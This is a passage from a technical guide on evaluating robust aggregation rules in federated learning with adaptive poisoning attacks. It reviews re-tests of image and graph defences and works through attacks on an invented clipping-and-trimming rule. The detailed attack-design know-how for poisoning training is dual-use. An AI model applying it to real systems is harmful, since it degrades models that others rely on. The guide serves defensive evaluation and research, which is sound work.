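| Attacker in the test | If the defence holds | If the defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Many clients, knows the rule and the honest updates | Good evidence of safety from weaker attackers with the same goal, provided the attack was well designed | The rule can fail badly, but the test does not show how likely this is |
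| Share of clients and sampling match a real system, knows the rule | Evidence for that system while its assumptions hold | That system is in danger |
| Knows neither the rule nor the updates, no communication | Little evidence of safety | An attacker with that many clients needs little else |

By this standard, the 2022 experiments support using norm bounding against untargeted attacks in very large federations that keep fake clients out. They don't show that robust rules are unnecessary elsewhere. XFED shows that attackers with 20% of clients don't need to collude, but not that anyone can obtain 20% of a billion phones. For a group of four hospitals, a realistic test needs a stronger attacker. A single malicious hospital takes part in every round and makes up 25% of the group, which is a larger share than in most of the experiments that critics call exaggerated.

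## How to run a fair adaptive test

After choosing how much power to give the attacker, a tester still has to build a good attack. Researchers have published two large re-tests of earlier defences for image classifiers and graph models. Many of the errors they found also occur in tests of aggregation rules.

### Thirteen image defences

Attacks on image classifiers change an image slightly so that a trained model mislabels it. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues asks anyone who proposes a defence to do the following, among other things:

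- State the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.
- Attack the complete defence, with settings tuned to it.
- Report accuracy without an attack.
- Check that attacks succeed more often when they get more steps, more distortion or more knowledge.
- Try any new attack on a model known to be weak.
- Release the code and the trained models.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defences do not.

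By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether those attacks were good enough. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, each built on a different idea, and reported results for all of them. They broke all 13, although nearly all had survived adaptive attacks by their own authors.

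The table gives four of the cases.

| Defence | Flaw in the original attack | Original result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Followed gradients that were valid only over tiny distances | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| The Odds Are Odd | Made images with unusually high confidence, which the defence detects | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| ME-Net | Did not average over the defence's random choices | 50% accuracy | 32% accuracy |
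| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Tried to fool every detector when fooling one was enough | 30% accuracy | 11% accuracy |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, listed reasons the original attack might have failed, and tested those reasons with small experiments. Their final attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced, which made errors easier to find. They also insist that the attacker's objective be "consistent", so that a higher value always means a stronger attack. The attack on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training broke this rule because it could raise its objective by fooling detectors that had no effect on the defence's decision.

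The same problems persist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a newer image defence, found very little robustness, and again attributed the earlier impression of robustness to the method of testing. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the image defences that do withstand adaptive tests have serious limitations, such as needing a lot of computation.

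### Seven graph defences

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An attacker can add or remove links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they sorted the defences by type and picked seven, mostly highly cited ones with public code.

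Adaptive attacks lowered the seven defences' robustness scores by 40% on average, compared with the usual attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than a network with no defence.

SVD-GCN, which simplifies the network to filter out unusual links, did worst. Standard attacks work poorly against it because they change links that the filter removes, and because the filter's gradients are too unstable to guide the search. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter during the search with weights that estimate how well each link would survive filtering. Changing 2% of the links then reduced accuracy to below 24%. They took three days to build a first working attack on SVD-GCN and half an hour to build one on another defence. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort of this kind to break it.

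Another of the seven, Soft-Median-GDC, combines information from neighbouring nodes with a smoothed median, so it closely resembles the aggregation rules in federated learning. It remained robust in some settings, but its gains were smaller than reported.

### What changes for aggregation rules

The advice to read the code, keep attacks simple and choose a consistent objective applies directly to aggregation, but other parts of the method need changes.

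Many aggregation rules lack a useful gradient for some inputs. If a trimmed mean over 50 clients drops ten values at each end, raising a value it keeps by 1 raises the result by 1/30, but raising a value it drops changes nothing. A gradient search that starts far outside the honest range therefore has no gradient to follow. It should start inside the range or use a smoothed version of the rule, though the final test must still use the real rule.

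Training also takes many rounds. Someone attacking an image classifier can choose the best attack for each image, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results that way. But someone attacking training has to settle on one plan that produces one model, so a tester can only compare complete training runs, which are slow and partly random.

The attacker controls several updates at once. With ten malicious clients and a million weights, the attacker has ten million numbers to choose, and the best attack may give different clients different roles.

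### The procedure

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and share of clients before running any attack.
2. Run the attack on a plain average. If it does no damage even with very large updates, the code is probably wrong.
3. Attack all parts of the defence together. The search may simplify a part, but the resulting updates must go through the complete defence.
4. Try several directions and objectives, including attacks that keep the same direction for the whole of training.
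5. Search for the best strength over several orders of magnitude, then more finely around the best value. Double the effort and check that the result no longer improves.
6. Vary the share of malicious clients from zero to beyond the limit that the defence claims to tolerate.
7. Repeat each important run with new random seeds. The worst of many noisy results exaggerates the damage, so repeat the winning attack on seeds that played no part in choosing it.
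8. Report accuracy without an attack and under the worst attack, not an average over attacks.
9. Release the code, settings and trained models.
10. Invite outsiders to attack the defence. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper that re-tested defences for every ten that proposed them.

A check from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) strengthens the second step. The tester alters an image classifier so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the attack. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to test the original defence. A tester of aggregation rules can similarly create a weakness by switching off part of the defence.

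The last adaptive attack should come after all the design decisions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this final attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

### A worked plan: clipping, then trimming

Consider an invented rule for 50 clients that claims to tolerate ten malicious ones. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It finds the median length τ of the 50 updates and shortens every longer update to τ.
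2. In each coordinate, it drops the ten largest and ten smallest values and averages the remaining 30.

Suppose the test assumes that an untargeted attacker knows the aggregation rule and sees the honest updates, and that all clients take part in every round.

#### A calculation before the experiments

A rough calculation shows how much damage a good search should find. Suppose the model has a million weights, and honest updates have standard deviation σ in each weight. Late in training, the true gradient is short compared with this noise, so the length of an honest update, and therefore τ, is about √1,000,000 · σ = 1,000σ.

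All ten malicious clients send the same very long update, with the same value in every coordinate. The server shortens it to a length of 1,000σ, which leaves σ per coordinate. About six of the 40 honest values lie above that. The trimmed mean drops the ten highest values, which are those six and four malicious ones, and the ten lowest, which are all honest. It averages the remaining six malicious and 24 honest values, which gives a shift of about 0.31σ.

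The malicious clients could instead put the whole length into one weight. The table compares both attacks on the complete rule and on each of its parts.

| Rule | Shift per weight, attack spread evenly | Shift in the target weight, attack on one weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, then a plain average | 0.20σ | 200σ |
| Trimmed mean only | 0.42σ | 0.42σ |
| Clipping, then trimmed mean | 0.31σ | 0.42σ |

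Trimming protects single weights but makes the evenly spread attack about 50% stronger than it is against clipping alone, so the experiments have to test each part of the defence separately. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar effect with ME-Net. They reduced the accuracy of ME-Net combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images) to 32%, while adversarial training alone reaches over 40%.

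The tester can also use the calculation to check the search. If the search, run on the attacker's private copy of the rule, finds a shift of only 0.1σ per weight under these conditions, it is faulty.

#### Checks on the set-up

The tester first trains without an attack, in separate runs with the rule, each of its parts and a plain average. Comparing these runs shows how much the rule reduces accuracy. Another run leaves out the ten clients that will become malicious, to separate the effect of losing their data from the effect of their updates.

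Next, the ten malicious clients send the honest mean multiplied by −100 to a server that takes a plain average. The honest clients contribute 0.8 times the honest mean and the malicious clients contribute −20 times it, so the model moves backwards at 19.2 times its normal speed and training should collapse.

To plant the weakness, the tester switches off clipping and has the server drop only the two highest and two lowest values in each coordinate. At least six malicious values then remain in each coordinate, however large they are, and at least eight remain if they all lie on the same side of the honest values. The tailored attack must defeat this weakened version before its failure against the real rule can count as evidence.

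#### The attacks

| Attack | If accuracy holds, the tester may claim | If accuracy falls sharply, the tester may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, flipped signs, flipped labels | The rule tolerates crude attacks and some faults | The rule is unsafe even against simple attacks |
| *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, with the strength searched in each round | The rule resists two published attacks at the best strengths found | Known attacks need only tuning to defeat the rule |
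| Honest mean plus γ times each of the three standard directions, run through the complete rule | Identical updates along these directions do little harm | An informed attacker can defeat the rule |
| One random set of signs, kept for the whole of training | Small errors in a fixed random direction do not build up enough to matter | A limit on the error in each round does not protect a long training run |
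| Ten updates close to zero | Attackers cannot easily stall training this way | Attackers can stall training without sending any outliers |
| Ten different updates, found by gradient search, that raise the loss on the attacker's data | A broader search also found no serious weakness | The standard directions missed a weakness |
| The most damaging attack above, using only the ten malicious clients' own clean updates | This attack depends on seeing the honest updates | The attacker does not need to see the honest updates |

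The updates close to zero lower the clipping threshold τ from the median length of the honest updates to about their 38th percentile, so the server shortens more honest updates. This could matter most with heterogeneous data, where clients with rare examples may send the longest updates.

Giving malicious clients different roles does not always help the attack. If five clients push half of the weights and five push the other half, each can shift the weights it targets by 1.41σ within the length limit. But each coordinate then has only five malicious values, so the average moves by about 0.15σ instead of 0.31σ. The gradient search can still find better ways to assign roles.

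The tester repeats the most damaging attacks with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11, 15 and 26 malicious clients, on both similar and heterogeneous data. With 26, the attackers are in the majority and this rule should fail. If it does not, the attack needs more work. The results with more than ten malicious clients show how quickly the rule breaks down beyond its stated limit. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) calls for defences whose breakdown is known when honest updates are widely dispersed, and this part of the test would measure that breakdown.

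If every attack fails, the tester can claim that none of them lowered accuracy by more than a stated number of points, for this model, these data and at most ten malicious clients out of 50. This doesn't show that the rule is secure, and backdoors need a separate test. If one attack succeeds, the rule has failed against that kind of attacker, though clipping may still be useful in another design.

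### Small differences and warning signs

When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran Min-Max against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, attackers who saw the honest updates had an impact of 27.8 points, and attackers who did not had an impact of 31.7. This seems impossible, because the better-informed attackers could have ignored the extra information and done equally well. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the gap to randomness, since each figure is an average of only three runs, with new initial weights and a new division of the data each time.

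This is plausible. Suppose the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of

3 · √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.4 points

A gap of 3.9 points or more in either direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The paper makes this comparison for Min-Max in 35 combinations of rule and dataset or model, so we should expect a few such gaps. A two-point advantage for a new attack or defence is therefore weak evidence after three runs. With the same spread, two points would equal two standard deviations only after about 18 runs of each. Using the same initial weights and the same division of data in both sets of runs would usually reduce the number needed.

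Randomness is a weaker explanation for some other results in the same paper. Against the trimmed mean on Purchase, Min-Max had an impact of 16.9 points when the attacker knew the honest updates and 26.8 when it didn't. Against Bulyan, the less-informed attackers did better in four of five settings, by as much as 8.5 points. The attack's objective may be the cause, since Min-Max maximises distance from the honest mean, and solving that problem more exactly need not do more damage.

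When a weaker attacker does more damage than a stronger one, the tester should improve the stronger attack and, until then, report the larger impact for both. For example, if an attack with a small budget of changed links did more damage than one with a larger budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues used its result for the larger budget too.

Other results should also make a tester suspicious:

- The tailored attack does no better than a standard one. ME-Net's original paper included two adaptive attacks that did worse than a more standard attack, a sign that they were poorly chosen.
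- Adding malicious clients reduces the damage.
- Doubling the number of search steps still increases the damage.
- Two similar objectives give very different results. In one image defence's original tests, one objective succeeded 8.5% of the time and a closely related one over 32%. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to a non-standard implementation of the attack.
- The attack fails even after the tester switches off the defence's random choices.

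### What shared tools can show

Software libraries make the routine parts of a test much easier. ByzFL, the library by González and colleagues, includes both clipping and the trimmed mean, so a tester could build something close to the invented rule in a few lines of code. The tester would have to check that ByzFL applies both steps when it searches for the best attack strength.

For each attack, ByzFL records the highest test accuracy in any round, then reports the lowest of these values. It is sound to judge a defence by its worst attack, but using the best round hides damage late in training, so a tester should also report the final accuracy.

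In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) tested six aggregation rules against six attacks on three datasets, in about 1,500 trials. They concluded that earlier papers may have overrated their defences by testing them in too few settings. They included all clients in every round because a random sample might contain a malicious majority, so the results do not cover systems that sample clients.

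Newer benchmarks are broader. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers both model and data poisoning, which researchers had often studied separately. *BackDFL* (2026) tests backdoors on seven datasets in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange updates without a central server. It describes some of its attacks as adaptive, but they come from earlier papers, so they were not designed for later defences.

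A fixed collection of attacks can show with little effort that a defence is broken. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a rule that rejects duplicates stops every attack in which malicious clients send identical updates, but small differences between the updates may defeat it.

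Mujkanovic and colleagues saved the altered graphs from their attacks as a "unit test" for new defences, and measured how misleading such a fixed collection can be. When the attack came before training, SVD-GCN scored at least 0.14 on their robustness scale against graphs made for the other models, slightly better than the 0.12 an undefended network scored against its own tailored attack. Against the attack designed for it, SVD-GCN scored 0.02.

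Testers cannot reuse a stored set of malicious updates, because a harmful update depends on the current model and on the other clients, so a shared tool has to store the code that generates the updates. It should also include attackers who react to the server's behaviour, such as the one in *Stealth by Conformity*, because a collection of attacks with preset strengths leaves them out.

It is less clear whether software can design the attack itself. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could test defences comprehensively. The best one at the time, AutoAttack, had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues asked language-model agents to break published image defences. One agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and a stronger model broke 21%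 of the real ones. Those scores are far too old to show what current models can do. An agent could be an additional outside attacker, but its failure to break a defence would be evidence of robustness only if it had succeeded against aggregation rules with planted weaknesses.

### Fairness to the defender

An attack should stay within the defence's stated limits. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an image defence that claims to resist changes up to a certain size. Showing that it fails against a different kind of change is useful research, but it does not refute the claim. For aggregation rules, the most important limit is the number of malicious clients. With 50 clients, Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 11 malicious ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied the malicious share on CIFAR-10 up to 24%, or 12 clients out of 50. A failure of Bulyan at that share would not contradict its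 guarantee.

Limits on the attacker's effort are harder to justify. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could run 100 search steps but not 1,000. If a defence holds only because the tester stopped the attack early, the result should not count in its favour.

The defence also needs suitable settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that several defences did poorly with their authors' recommended settings. They tuned each defence to resist adaptive attacks better without losing normal accuracy, and tuned the undefended network the same way. They also ran every defence with its original settings. A tester of the invented rule should likewise report results for both the recommended τ and a tuned one, and tune the rules it is compared with just as carefully.

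A fair comparison between defences also requires the attacker to put equal effort into each one. If one defence faces an attack built for it and another faces only standard attacks, the second will probably look better even if it is not.

Using the original code prevents many disputes. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the defences for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took five times as long as evaluating them, and a rebuilt defence may contain errors that weaken it. Tramèr and colleagues used the original code, which was public or available on request for all 13 defences they tested. Before publishing, they contacted all 13 teams and offered them their attack code or the altered images. Twelve teams replied, and all confirmed that the attacks worked.
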